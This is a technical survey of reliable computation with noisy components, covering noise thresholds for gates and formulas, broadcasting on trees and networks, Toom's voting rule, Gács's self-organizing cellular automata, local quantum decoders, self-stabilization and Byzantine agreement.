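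Belief propagation has to pass precise probabilities up the tree, and rounding them off lowers the noise level at which the bit can be recovered. If each node has three children, an observer can work up from the leaves, setting each node to the majority of the three values below it. This is von Neumann's majority map again, and it fails above ε = 16.7%, although counting all the leaves works up to 21.1%. *Reconstruction on Trees and Low-Degree Polynomials* cites a more general proof that no method limited to a fixed set of messages works all the way to the threshold, even for a symmetric bit.

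### Several parents per node

A node in a tree has only one parent, so it cannot detect an error in the bit it receives. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) studies layered networks in which each node has several parents, picked at random from the layer above. The node receives one bit from each parent over a noisy edge and outputs the majority. The nodes themselves compute without error.

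With three parents per node, the bit survives to any depth if ε is below 1/6 and layer k has at least C log k nodes, where C is a constant that depends on ε. If ε is above 1/6, the bit disappears unless the layers grow exponentially. Von Neumann's noisy majority gates have the same limit, because moving the noise from the gates to the wires does not change the noise level below which voting removes errors faster than noise adds them. At ε = 10%, the share of wrong nodes in a large layer levels off at about 5.8% as depth increases.

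The logarithm comes from the small probability, in each layer, that noise makes most of the nodes wrong, after which the later layers would preserve the wrong value. This probability falls exponentially with the size of the layer. If layer k has C log k nodes, the probability is about k to some negative power. For large enough C, these probabilities have a finite sum, which the designer can make small by using larger layers near the start.

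Smaller layers fail whatever rule the nodes use. All 3L edges into a layer of L nodes output coin tosses with probability (2ε)^(3L), and when they do, no information about the root gets past that layer. Makur and colleagues show that this probability is at least 1/k for layer k if L is at most log k/(3 log(1/(2ε))). The sum of 1/k over all layers is infinite, so the information is certain to be lost eventually.

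Because the required size grows logarithmically, it only doubles between layer 1,000 and layer 1,000,000. In a tree, by contrast, the root's bit disappears at any error rate above zero unless the number of nodes per level grows exponentially.

The more important difference is who can use the information. At ε = 10%, a tree with three children per node also preserves the root's bit, and an observer who reads all the leaves can recover it at least 86% of the time. But level 40 has about 10^19 leaves, and each matches the root only 50.007% of the time. An observer must combine the leaves to recover the bit reliably, and no node in the tree does that. A layered network keeps each node likely to be right, so a reader can look at a single node, and a node can act on its own value.

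Makur and colleagues also ask whether a better rule than majority could tolerate more noise. Evans and Schulman's bound on information also applies to networks when summed over every path from the root. With three parents per node, it shows that no rule works above ε = 21.1% unless the layers grow exponentially. Between 16.7% and 21.1%, no rule can keep single nodes informative in more than a vanishing share of these random networks. It is not known whether all the nodes in a layer of logarithmic size could together still reveal the bit, but Makur and colleagues conjecture that they cannot.

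Makur and colleagues also build networks with fixed rather than random wiring, using expander graphs, in which any small group of nodes has almost as many distinct children as outgoing edges. If a few nodes are wrong, hardly any node in the next layer has two of them as parents, so a majority vote among each node's parents corrects nearly all of the errors. With enough parents per node, this works for any ε below 50%.

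### Why a grid forgets

Giving each node several parents may not preserve the bit if those parents are always neighbours. In a two-dimensional grid, layer k is a row of k+1 nodes, and each node except the two at the ends has two adjacent parents in the row above. Although the rows are much longer than the logarithm of their depth, Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2020) conjecture in *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids* that the bit disappears at every error rate above zero, whichever rule the nodes all use. They prove this for AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and for XOR, which outputs 1 if the inputs differ.

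Bresler, Guo and Polyanskiy (2022), in *Linear Programs with Polynomial Coefficients and Applications to 1D Cellular Automata*, give a computer-assisted proof that broadcasting on the grid is impossible under every rule, but only for sufficiently small ε. Earlier results rule it out when ε is above about 10.5%. The range in between is open because nobody has proved that more noise always makes broadcasting harder.

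Whether the bit survives can depend on how the nodes are wired. When each node computes the NAND of its two parents, a random layered network preserves the bit for any ε below 8.86%, but the grid loses it even when ε is tiny.

Makur and colleagues base their conjecture about grids on one-dimensional cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly update from their neighbours' values. Successive rows of a grid behave much like one such row at successive moments. Noise keeps creating islands, or runs of wrong values in a row of right ones. A node at the edge of a large island receives one value from inside and one from outside, which don't easily distinguish the island from its surroundings, so a simple rule cannot reliably remove it. In a three-dimensional grid, each layer is a surface, so an island has corners where a suitable rule can start to shrink it. Makur and colleagues therefore conjecture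 that such grids can preserve a bit if the noise is low enough.

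## How much noise gates can tolerate, and what redundancy costs

A gate that errs with probability ε, like a noisy edge in a tree, passes on at most a fraction (1−2ε)² of the information that reaches it. In a circuit, unlike in a broadcast, information flows from many inputs to one top gate. The limit on each gate therefore implies an error rate above which no circuit design is reliable, however many gates it uses.

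### Why some error rates defeat every circuit

Von Neumann showed that three-input majority gates stop correcting errors at ε = 1/6, but this left open whether a better arrangement could cope with every error rate below 50%. According to Evans and Schulman, Pippenger was the first to prove, in 1988, that formulas cannot.

His argument treats a formula for a large function as a relay for one bit. In a formula of k-input gates, at most k^(L−1) inputs can reach the output through fewer than L gates. If a function depends on more inputs than that, at least one of them, x, must pass through at least L gates on every route. When all the other inputs are fixed at values for which the answer still depends on x, the formula only carries x to its output. Each gate on the way adds noise, and the loss can be made up only by combining several inputs.

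Pippenger proved that k inputs are not enough if ε is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), which is the same as k(1−2ε) ≤ 1. Feder soon extended this to circuits. In 1999 Evans and Schulman replaced 1−2ε with its square, so that the condition became k(1−2ε)² ≤ 1, or

ε ≥ 1/2 − 1/(2√k).

This is the Kesten–Stigum condition with k inputs per gate in place of b branches per node. It lowered the limit for three-input gates from 33.3% to 21.1%.

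In a circuit, one gate's output can feed many others, so the information on different wires may overlap. Evans and Schulman handle this by counting paths, as Sun explains. Each path from x through m gates contributes (1−2ε)^(2m) bits, and a set of wires carries at most the sum over all paths leading to it. The proof adds gates one at a time. A new gate's output adds at most (1−2ε)² of what its input wires would have added, which matches the bound because every path to those wires becomes one gate longer.

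Summing over all n inputs of a function gives

n(1−h(δ)) ≤ (k(1−2ε)²)^d

when k(1−2ε)² is above 1. Here d is the depth of the circuit, δ is the permitted error, and 1−h(δ) is the information in an answer with that error, which is 1 bit for a perfect answer and 0 for a coin toss. When k(1−2ε)² is 1 or less, the right-hand side is at most 1 at any depth, so 1−h(δ) cannot exceed 1/n. With three-input gates that err 25% of the time, a circuit for a function of 1,000 inputs is therefore wrong at least 48.1% of the time in the worst case, and for a million inputs at least 49.94%. (Small functions escape the limit. One such gate still computes the majority of three bits correctly 75% of the time.)

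The loss is worst for distant inputs. A 2022 paper about neural networks that pass messages along graphs bounds one input's contribution at (k(1−2ε)²)^d bits, where d now counts the gates between that input and the output (*Oversquashing in GNNs through the lens of information contraction and graph expansion*). In the same example, an input 20 gates away contributes at most 0.003 bits.

### Exact limits for formulas

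Because the inputs to a gate in a formula err independently, researchers have found the exact noise threshold for gates with two inputs or any odd number of inputs.

| Inputs per gate | Pippenger and Feder: impossible from | Evans and Schulman: impossible from | Exact threshold for formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 14.6% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 21.1% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 25% | unknown |
| 5 | 40% | 27.6% | 23.3% |
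| 7 | 42.9% | 31.1% | 27.1% |

Hajek and Weller proved the value for three inputs, and Evans and Schulman extended it in 2003 to every odd k:

β_k = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k·C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. This is the error rate at which a majority gate stops strengthening a weak signal. One input decides the vote only if the other k−1 split evenly, which for nearly random bits has probability C(k−1, (k−1)/2)/2^(k−1). With k inputs, a perfect gate multiplies a weak bias by k times that probability, or 1.5 for three inputs and 1.875 for five. Noise multiplies it by 1−2ε. With five inputs the signal therefore grows only if 1−2ε is above 8/15, which means ε below 7/30.

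The harder part is showing that no other gate does better than majority. Following Hajek and Weller, Evans and Schulman plot each wire as a point whose coordinates are its chances of being wrong when x is 0 and when x is 1. They draw a four-sided region with corners at (0,1) and (1,0), which represent wires stuck at a constant, and at (a,a) and (1−a,1−a). If all of a gate's inputs lie in this region and ε is at least β_k, the output lies in a smaller region of the same kind, with a replaced by the error rate of a majority gate's output. The output probabilities depend linearly on each input's point, so checking the corners is enough.

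As x passes through more gates, the region shrinks towards the line between the two constants, where a wire carries no information about x. At ε = 20%, a bit that starts out correct is wrong 42% of the time after ten layers of three-input majority gates. Nine layers of three-input gates can combine at most 3⁹ = 19,683 inputs, so any formula of such gates for a function that depends on more inputs than that must send at least one of them through ten or more layers. The formula's output is therefore wrong at least 42% of the time for some combination of input values.

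Gates with an even number of inputs are harder to analyse because, as Unger explains, a majority vote among the inputs cannot output 1 for exactly half of the possible inputs. For two-input NAND gates, Evans and Pippenger found a limit of (3−√7)/4, or about 8.86%. They proved that reliable computation is impossible above this limit only for formulas made of NAND gates with noisy inputs. Unger proved the same limit for formulas that have perfect inputs and use any of the 16 types of two-input gate.

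Some noisy gates strengthen the signal, so Unger could not simply show that every gate weakens it. Consider an OR gate with ε = 10%. Each input is 0 about 80% of the time, and its probability of being 0 is 0.1 higher when x is 0 than when x is 1. At the output this gap grows to 0.128. But the output is 0 only about 61% of the time, so a second OR gate that combines two such outputs reduces the gap to 0.126, and a third layer reduces it further. Unger therefore multiplies the gap by a factor that is larger when a wire's value is more heavily biased toward 0 or 1, and proves that this product never grows.

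The exact threshold is still unknown for gates with an even number of inputs, starting at four. Mozeika and Saad (2012), in *On reliable computation by noisy random Boolean formulas*, found a limit for randomly grown formulas whose gates output 0 and 1 equally often over all possible inputs. With four inputs this limit is 1/6, the same as with three. Unbalanced gates might tolerate more noise, as NAND does among two-input gates.

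### What remains open for circuits

Circuits may tolerate more noise than formulas. With three-input gates, known designs work up to 16.7% noise, and nobody has ruled out reliable circuits between 16.7% and 21.1%. With two-input gates, the unresolved range is 8.9% to 14.6%. Reusing a gate's output gives the designer more freedom, but it also makes the inputs to later gates depend on each other, and the geometric proof requires independent inputs.

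Unger conjectures that his threshold also holds for circuits. Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2020), in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, knew of no set of gates for which circuits and formulas have different thresholds. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* states the thresholds for circuits as a fact, but the proofs cover only formulas. *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (Mozeika, Saad and Raymond, 2010) adds some support from physics. It analyses large layered circuits with random wiring and shows that the same thresholds appear as phase transitions, like a magnet losing its magnetisation at a certain temperature. But random wiring reveals little about what the best possible circuit could do.

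Evans and Schulman's 1999 bound still seems to be the best known for circuits of binary gates. Sun listed whether it is optimal as an open question in 2025, and *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) still relies on it. *Doeblin Curves* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends bounds of this kind to gates with more than two possible output values, but does not narrow the gap for binary circuits.

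### Changing the gates or the noise

These thresholds assume that every gate errs at the same rate. Shutty and colleagues consider formulas in which XOR gates never err and AND gates err with probability ε. The threshold is then exactly 1/6, almost twice what it is when all the two-input gates are noisy.

It matches the figure for three-input majority gates because a designer can build a majority gate from XOR and AND gates. To find the majority of x, y and z, the designer XORs x with y, XORs x with z, ANDs the two results and XORs the outcome with x. The AND gate outputs 1 only if x differs from both of the others, and the last XOR then flips x to the majority value. Only one of these gates is noisy, so the circuit behaves like a single majority gate with error rate ε.

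Shutty and colleagues needed a new argument to show that perfect XOR gates give no further help, because Pippenger's relay argument fails when a chain of perfect XOR gates can carry a bit any distance without loss. They first prove the limit for XOR gates that err slightly. They then show that the error rates at which reliable computation is impossible form a closed set, one that includes its boundary, so the limit also holds when the XOR gates never err.

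Their proof also gives a test for any set of gates, in circuits as well as formulas. If the designer may choose between circuits at random, reliable computation is possible exactly when the gates can form both a NOT gate that is right more than half the time and an amplifier, which takes many independent bits with a slight bias and outputs one bit with a larger bias.

The direction of errors matters too. Sun's version of the path argument covers gates that err at different rates in the two directions. If a gate only ever turns 0s into 1s, with probability a, it can pass on up to 1−a of the information, rather than (1−2a)². For three-input gates, the argument then rules out reliable computation only when a is at least 66.7%. Extra symbols can also help. Tan and colleagues show that two-input gates with three symbols can compute with ordinary bits up to an error rate of 1/6, because the third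 symbol can signal that an error has occurred.

### How many gates reliability costs

In von Neumann's multiplexing, a bundle's risk of failure falls exponentially as the bundle grows. A circuit of N gates has about N bundles that can fail. To keep the total risk below a target ε_L, each bundle's risk must be below about ε_L/N, so the bundle size has to grow in proportion to log(N/ε_L). For a fixed target, about N log N gates are enough. Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved this rigorously in 1977, and Pippenger gave a version with explicit wiring in 1985.

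Some functions do need the extra logarithm. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, so flipping any input always changes the answer. With perfect gates, the parity of n bits takes n−1 XOR gates. Suppose m noisy gates read an input. With probability at least ε^m, they all behave as if that input had the opposite value, and nothing later in the circuit can detect this. If ε is 1% and two gates read each of a million inputs, this happens to at least 100 inputs on average, and the circuit's answer is right only about half the time. To prevent this, m has to grow in proportion to log n, and the total number of gates in proportion to n log n.

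Dobrushin and Ortyukov also published this lower bound in 1977, but Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis later found errors in the proof. In 1991 they proved the bound for parity by replacing the faulty steps with new arguments. In 1994 Péter Gács and Anna Gál proved the more general claim that a function needs on the order of s log s noisy gates if it has some input at which flipping any one of s bits changes the answer.

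Pippenger showed in 1985 that almost all functions of n bits need only a constant factor more gates when the gates are noisy. Almost all of these functions have no structure that a designer could exploit, so they need about 2^n/n gates even when the gates are perfect, and error correction can be organised so that the number of gates it adds grows no faster than that. The result is of limited practical help because the functions people build circuits for are far from typical.

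Reliable circuits also have to be deeper. With perfect k-input gates, a function of n inputs needs a depth of at least log n/log k. For large n, the inequality from the path argument raises this minimum to about log n/log(k(1−2ε)²). With three-input gates, the minimum rises by 4% at ε = 1%, by 68% at ε = 10%, and to 3.4 times the original at ε = 16%. In the other direction, Shutty and colleagues prove that whenever a set of gates can compute reliably at all, reliability increases the depth by at most a constant factor.

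### Taylor's memories

Reliable storage takes fewer components than reliable computation. In 1968 M. G. Taylor designed a memory that needs only a fixed number of components per stored bit, however large the memory is, even though all its registers and correcting gates are unreliable.

Taylor's design uses a low-density parity-check code, in which each bit takes part in a few checks and each check covers a few bits. At every time step, small noisy circuits recompute each bit from its checks. These circuits do not have to grow with the memory, so the number of components is proportional to the amount of data. Below a threshold component error rate, the risk of losing the data in any one step still falls as the memory gets larger. Taylor counted data as intact if a perfect decoder could still read it, which is an easier standard than delivering an answer through noisy gates. Computing is also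 harder than storing data because the code spreads the data over a large block, while a logic gate has to act on particular bits of the data.

### Language models on faulty hardware

Engineers largely lost interest in unreliable components once digital hardware became almost free of errors, but AI's energy demand has revived the subject. The energy needed to switch a gate grows with the square of the voltage, so running a chip at low voltage saves power, but the chip then makes more errors. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, October 2026) reports simulations of language models trained on such hardware.

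The hypothetical chip adds up long sums of products and checks itself after every four. If a check fails, it drops those four products and continues from the previous total, so an error of any size only removes four terms from the sum. The simulation drops each block of four independently with probability p, for 17 values of p between 0 and 20%. It applies these faults only to the main matrix multiplications, which make up more than 99% of the arithmetic in large models, and runs everything else without faults. This is an easier setting than von Neumann's, where nothing flags a wrong output and the correcting gates also err.

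McCourt and colleagues trained thousands of models with between 8 million and 930 million parameters, using the same fault rate in training and in use. The comparison models, trained without faults, broke down when faults appeared. At high fault rates, more training data could make them worse.

To measure the cost, they find the size η of a fault-free model that predicts text as well as a given faulty model with N parameters. The ratio η/N is the share of the model that does useful work, and its inverse corresponds to redundancy. In ordinary models, the part of the prediction error that comes from limited size follows a power law, so its logarithm falls in a straight line as n = ln(N/N₀) grows, where N₀ is a reference size of 40 million parameters. With faults, McCourt and colleagues had to add a curved term:

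ln L_N = α₀ − α₁n − α₂n².

As p rises, α₁ falls and α₂ rises from zero, so models improve more slowly with size at first and then faster. Setting this error equal to that of a fault-free model gives

ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²,

with c₁ = 1 − α₁(p)/α₁(0) and c₂ = α₂(p)/α₁(0). The curve has its minimum at the critical size N* = N₀·exp(c₁/(2c₂)). Below N*, larger models devote a smaller share of their parameters to useful work. Above it, the share rises again.

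If the models' protection came from simple repetition, the share should keep falling towards zero. McCourt and colleagues therefore suspect that training produces something closer to the codes in Taylor's memories, whose redundancy stays fixed as they grow. The evidence is indirect because they have not identified such a code inside a trained model. They also trained their six largest designs on at most 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the results for unlimited data at those sizes depend on a fitted correction.

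The fitted curve cannot continue forever, because it would eventually predict that faulty models are better than fault-free ones of the same size. What happens instead depends on whether faults raise the lowest error that a model of any size can reach. The fits rest on the assumption that they do not. If they do, η eventually stops growing and the useful share falls to zero after all. The largest models were too far from that lowest error to show whether faults raise it.

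McCourt and colleagues conjecture that the useful share always stays above some positive constant if the fault rate is below a certain threshold. They estimate that testing this at around 100 billion parameters would take about 100 million GPU-hours, compared with the 40,000 they used.

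## Systems that repair themselves without a central controller

Von Neumann's bundles and Taylor's memories need wires between parts that may be far apart. Gács (1986) objects in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* that such wiring cannot fit into three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and that longer wires are less reliable. The designs also assume that the wiring plan never fails.

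Cellular automata avoid both problems. They consist of cells arranged in a row, grid or lattice, each with two or more possible states. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its nearest neighbours. All cells follow the same rule, so only the rule has to be immune to errors. In the noisy version, each cell breaks the rule with probability ε at each step.

The simplest task for such an array is to store one bit. All cells start at 0 or all start at 1, and the bit is preserved if most cells still hold the starting value much later. A finite array cannot store the bit forever, because noise will eventually flip every cell in the same step. Researchers therefore ask whether the storage time grows without limit as the array gets larger, and they usually study this on an infinite array.

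### Why an ordinary majority vote fails

An obvious rule for a grid is that each cell takes the majority value of itself and its four nearest neighbours. Suppose the grid should be all 0s, and noise has created a square island of 1s. Each corner cell of the island has two neighbours that are also 1, which with its own value makes three votes out of five, so it stays at 1. Without further noise, the island never shrinks.

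Balanced noise, which produces 0s and 1s equally often, wears the corners away. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) reports simulations and informal arguments suggesting that an island n cells wide then disappears in about n² steps. Its edges therefore retreat at a speed of about 1/n, which is slower for larger islands. If the noise favours 1s even slightly, it also pushes the edges outward at a small but constant speed. When an island is large enough, this outward push is faster than the retreat, and the island grows.

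Nobody has settled whether the five-cell vote preserves a stored bit when the noise is exactly balanced. A related rule, modelled on the physics of a magnet, preserves one under balanced noise, but it too loses the bit if the noise slightly favours one value.

### Toom's rule

The Russian mathematician Andrei Toom solved the problem in the 1970s with an asymmetric voting rule. In the best-known version, each cell takes the majority value of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The table shows what this rule does to a 3×3 island of wrong 1s when no new errors occur.

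| Step | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Wrong cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 |

The north-eastern corner changes to 0 first because its northern and eastern neighbours both hold 0. The two cells next to it then also have 0s to their north and east, so the rule removes one diagonal per step.

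The same thing happens to an island of any shape. A right-angled triangle can be drawn around it, with the right angle in the south-west. A cell just west of the triangle stays at 0 because it and its northern neighbour both vote 0. A cell just south of the triangle stays at 0 because it and its eastern neighbour both vote 0. A cell on the slanted side turns to 0 because its northern and eastern neighbours are both outside the triangle. The slanted side therefore moves inward by one cell per step, however large the island is. A small amount of noise slows this down but does not reverse it, even if the noise always produces 1s.

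Toom also found an exact test for which two-state monotone rules erase every finite island. A rule is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Each set of neighbours whose 0s are enough to force a 0 has a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. The rule erases every finite island of 1s exactly when no point lies in all of these hulls. For Toom's rule, the smallest such sets are three pairs of cells, whose hulls are the three sides of a triangle and have no point in common. The five-cell vote fails the test because any three of its cells include either the central cell or two opposite neighbours, so every hull contains the centre.

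Toom's stability theorem extends this to constant noise. Suppose that for any k pairs of a cell and a time step, the probability that the rule is broken at all k is at most ε^k. Then any monotone two-state rule that erases all finite islands of 1s keeps an array that starts with all 0s mostly at 0. The probability that any given cell is 1 stays below a bound that does not depend on time and tends to zero as ε does. Toom's rule treats 0s and 1s alike, so it also keeps an all-1 array mostly at 1.

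Under this condition, faulty cells can take whichever value does the most harm, but an opponent cannot choose where faults occur. In a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 cells, an opponent who could corrupt any 0.1% of the cells at each step could place 100,000 faults per step. A diagonal has at most 10,000 cells, so the opponent could enlarge an island much faster than Toom's rule shrinks it.

The theorem does not hold for all rules. *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* (2013) cites Toom's example of a three-state rule that erases islands but fails under noise. *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (2022) notes that some island-erasing rules also become unstable if cells randomly skip updates. Toom's own rule still works when the cells do not update in unison.

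### How much noise Toom's rule tolerates

Proofs of the theorem trace each wrong cell back to the faults that caused it. If a cell is wrong although it obeyed the rule, at least two of the three cells it read must have been wrong one step earlier. Each of those was either faulty or had two wrong predecessors of its own. *A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) shows that these causes always include a tree with at most 4(n−1) links, where n is the number of faults in the tree. Gács applies this to a three-dimensional computer based on Toom's rule, where at most 48 × 1152^(4(n−1)) trees with n faults can end at a given cell. Each tree occurs with probability at most ε^n, so their total probability stays small if ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

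Counting every conceivable tree makes this bound very pessimistic. *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours* (2022) proves that Toom's rule on its own tolerates an error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. In experiments by the physicist Charles Bennett, described in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays* (Gács, 1989), the rule kept its memory at error rates up to about 5%. Gács's 2023 survey gives 6%, about 20,000 times the rate proved in 2022.

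### A computer made of voting planes

In 1988 Gács and John Reif used Toom's rule to build a reliable computer. They start with any one-dimensional cellular automaton, since a suitable one can carry out any computation, and replace each cell with a plane of cells that all hold the same state. At each step, every cell first applies Toom's rule within its plane, then applies the original automaton's rule to its own state and the states of the matching cells in the neighbouring planes.

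Most error-correcting schemes have to decode the data before computing and encode the result afterwards. In this design, every copy computes directly, so the repetition that protects the data also protects the computation. Gács called it the simplest design for reliable computation yet proposed.

For a computation that uses S cells for T steps, planes with sides proportional to log(ST) are large enough, so each symbol needs a number of copies proportional to log²(ST). The protected computation takes no more steps than the original. Von Neumann's circuits need a number of copies proportional only to the logarithm, not its square, but they can connect any two parts.

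Gács points out two physical problems with the three-dimensional computer. Correcting errors inevitably produces heat, and each cell would need its own line to supply energy and carry the heat away. He argues that there is room for these lines only if the array has at most two dimensions. The computer also depends on all the cells in a plane updating at the same moment. In 1989 he designed a two-dimensional computer, but it is far more complicated because a plane has no spare dimensions in which to repeat each symbol.

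### One dimension and the positive rates conjecture

In a single row of cells, a majority vote among each cell and its two neighbours cannot remove an island of two or more 1s, because each end cell has a neighbour that agrees with it. Noise makes the two ends drift at random. This drift can erase an island, but the average time is infinite, and new islands keep forming. Gács estimated in 1986 that the row loses its stored bit after about 1/ε² steps.

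Better voting rules do not help. Gray (1982), in *The Positive Rates Problem for Attractive Nearest Neighbor Spin Systems on Z*, proved that monotone two-state rows whose cells see only their nearest neighbours always lose the information they store when cells update at random times. He later proved the same for cells that update simultaneously. In one dimension, a monotone rule can erase islands of 1s or islands of 0s, but not both. One-dimensional magnets also lose their magnetisation at any temperature above absolute zero.

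Such results supported the conjecture that every one-dimensional cellular automaton eventually loses all information about its starting state if noise can put any cell into any state. If this conjecture, known as the positive rates conjecture, were true, the rule and the noise level would limit how long a row of cells can store a bit, and adding cells could not extend that time beyond the limit.

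Gács refuted the conjecture in 1986 by working out a proposal that Georgii Kurdyumov had sketched in 1978. He reasoned that to recognise a large island as an error, the row has to carry information reliably over long distances, which requires cells with different jobs. His cells form blocks of a fixed length P, and each cell's job depends on its position in the block and the current phase of a work cycle. During one cycle, a block decodes its stored information, computes the next state of a single larger cell, and stores the result in encoded form. It repeats the work several times per cycle because one error could spoil a single attempt.

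The larger cells obey the same rule as the original ones, so P of them form a larger block, which simulates a still larger cell made of P² original cells, and so on. A block can correct a few scattered errors. A dense cluster of errors can ruin the block, but at the next level this is one faulty cell, which the larger block corrects. Since it takes several errors close together to ruin a block, faults become rarer with each level. Concatenated quantum codes use the same principle. The number of levels grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation's size, so the overhead in cells and time is a power of the logarithm of that size.

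The hardest part is keeping the blocks intact, because each cell's position and phase are stored as data that noise can corrupt. Boris Tsirelson had already designed a one-dimensional memory with a similar hierarchy, but in his design a fixed, error-free plan specified what each cell did at each moment. In Gács's design noise can corrupt the plan, so the cells have to restore it while they are using it.

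Gács's theorem establishes only that some positive error rate is tolerable, without giving a figure. The cells are also extremely complicated, with between 2²⁴ and 2⁴⁰⁰ states each, according to a rough estimate cited in *A local automaton for the 2D toric code* (Balasubramanian, Davydova and Lake, 2024). In 2001 Gács published a version that works without a common clock. The paper is more than 200 pages long, and Lawrence Gray wrote a separate reader's guide to it. Nobody has found a simple one-dimensional rule that does the same job. A two-state rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin published in 1978 erases islands of both kinds, but Kihong Park showed in 1996 that it fails under strongly biased noise.

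### Local decoders for quantum codes

Quantum computers have given these automata a practical use. A quantum code spreads data over many qubits and uses checks that show where an error lies without revealing the data. A decoder works out the correction from the results of these checks, called the syndrome. Most designs send every syndrome to a central computer, which has to become faster or larger as the quantum machine grows. A local decoder instead puts a small processor at each site and connects each one only to its neighbours.

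In the toric and surface codes, which arrange qubits on a grid, a chain of errors triggers checks only at its two ends. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare this with a row of bits, where an island of flipped bits can be detected only at its edges. They therefore based their decoder on Tsirelson's one-dimensional memory instead of Toom's rule. The decoder preserves quantum data even though its own operations can fail, but it still needs a fixed plan.

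*Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (Dünnweber, Styliaris and Trivedi, 2026) removes the need for the plan by having each site record its position and its next step. Toom's rule repairs these records, and Gács's levels of simulation organise the correction of the quantum data. The paper proves that this two-dimensional system, with the same local rule at every site, can store and process quantum information when the error rate is below some positive threshold. Whether one dimension is enough remains open.

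Decoders tolerate much more noise if their processors never fail. Selub, Bhardwaj and Lake (2026) assume this in *Local decoders for fault-tolerant quantum computation and translation-invariant stabilizer codes*. Their decoder moves the failed checks in each cluster towards one corner, where they meet and cancel out. In simulations of a surface-code memory with noisy checks, it works up to an error rate of about 1.1%. They put the threshold of Balasubramanian and colleagues' decoder at no more than about 0.01%, and expect the threshold of Dünnweber and colleagues' decoder to be too small for practical use. Nobody has shown that this gap of at least a hundredfold is unavoidable, so it may partly reflect the particular designs.

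Noise in the checks also makes a large difference. With perfect checks, the decoder in *Fast offline decoding with local message-passing automata* (2025) tolerates an error rate of about 7.3% on the toric code, and Winter, Guedes and Müller report 7.4% for the decoder in *High-performance cellular automaton decoders for quantum repetition and toric code* (2026). With noisy checks, Winter and colleagues find evidence that their decoder has no threshold, although it suppresses errors well at the sizes they simulated.

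### Recovering after the faults stop

In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, a revision of his 2001 paper, Gács (2018) describes much of the one-dimensional problem as self-stabilization, or recovery from a mess of any size and content. Edsger Dijkstra had introduced this idea for networks of computers without constant noise. In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (1974), he calls a system self-stabilizing if, from any starting state, it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves and then stays in legitimate states.

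Dijkstra's first example is a ring of N+1 machines that must take turns. A machine may act only when it holds a privilege, which works like a token passed round the ring. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine holds a privilege. Each machine stores a number from 0 to K−1, where K is greater than N, and can read only its own number and that of its left-hand neighbour. Machine 0 holds a privilege when the two numbers are equal, and it moves by adding 1 to its own number, going back to 0 after K−1. Every other machine holds a privilege when the two numbers differ, and it moves by copying its neighbour's number. Privileged machines move one at a time, in any order.

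In a ring of four machines with K = 4, if all four numbers are 0, only machine 0 is privileged, and it changes the state to 1000. Machines 1, 2 and 3 then move in turn, giving 1100, 1110 and 1111, and machine 0 is privileged again. If a fault leaves the ring at 2032, all four machines are privileged. If machine 2 moves first, then machine 1, then machine 2 again, the ring passes through 2002 and 2202 to 2222, where only machine 0 is privileged.

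Other orders take longer but always succeed. Some machine can always move, because if machines 1 to N all match their neighbours, all the numbers are equal and machine 0 can move. Machines 1 to N cannot copy forever without a new number from machine 0, so machine 0 keeps moving and runs through all K numbers. The other N machines hold at most N different numbers, so they lack at least one. Once machine 0 holds that number, it cannot move again until the number has passed through every other machine to its left-hand neighbour, and by then all the numbers are equal. Pang and co-authors later showed that K = N is also enough and that K = N−1 is not.

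Dijkstra stressed that the machines could not all be identical. Machine 0 follows a different rule from the others, whereas Toom's and Gács's cells all follow the same one. His guarantee also requires a long enough period without faults. A larger ring takes longer to recover, because a correct number has to travel all the way round it, and it has more frequent faults because it has more machines. At any fixed error rate, new faults will therefore usually hit a large enough ring before it has recovered.

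### Agreement when some participants lie

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied persistent faults of any kind, including different false messages sent to different participants. They described the problem in terms of Byzantine generals. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the one he sent.

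With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, while lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. If lieutenant 2 is the traitor, lieutenant 1 must attack, because the loyal commander ordered it. But the commander may be the traitor and have sent the lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he attacks in both. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must retreat when the commander tells him to. So if the commander is the traitor and sends these different orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

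The argument extends to f traitors among 3f generals. If some method worked for 3f generals, three generals could use it by each simulating f of them, and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with f traitors therefore requires at least 3f+1 generals.

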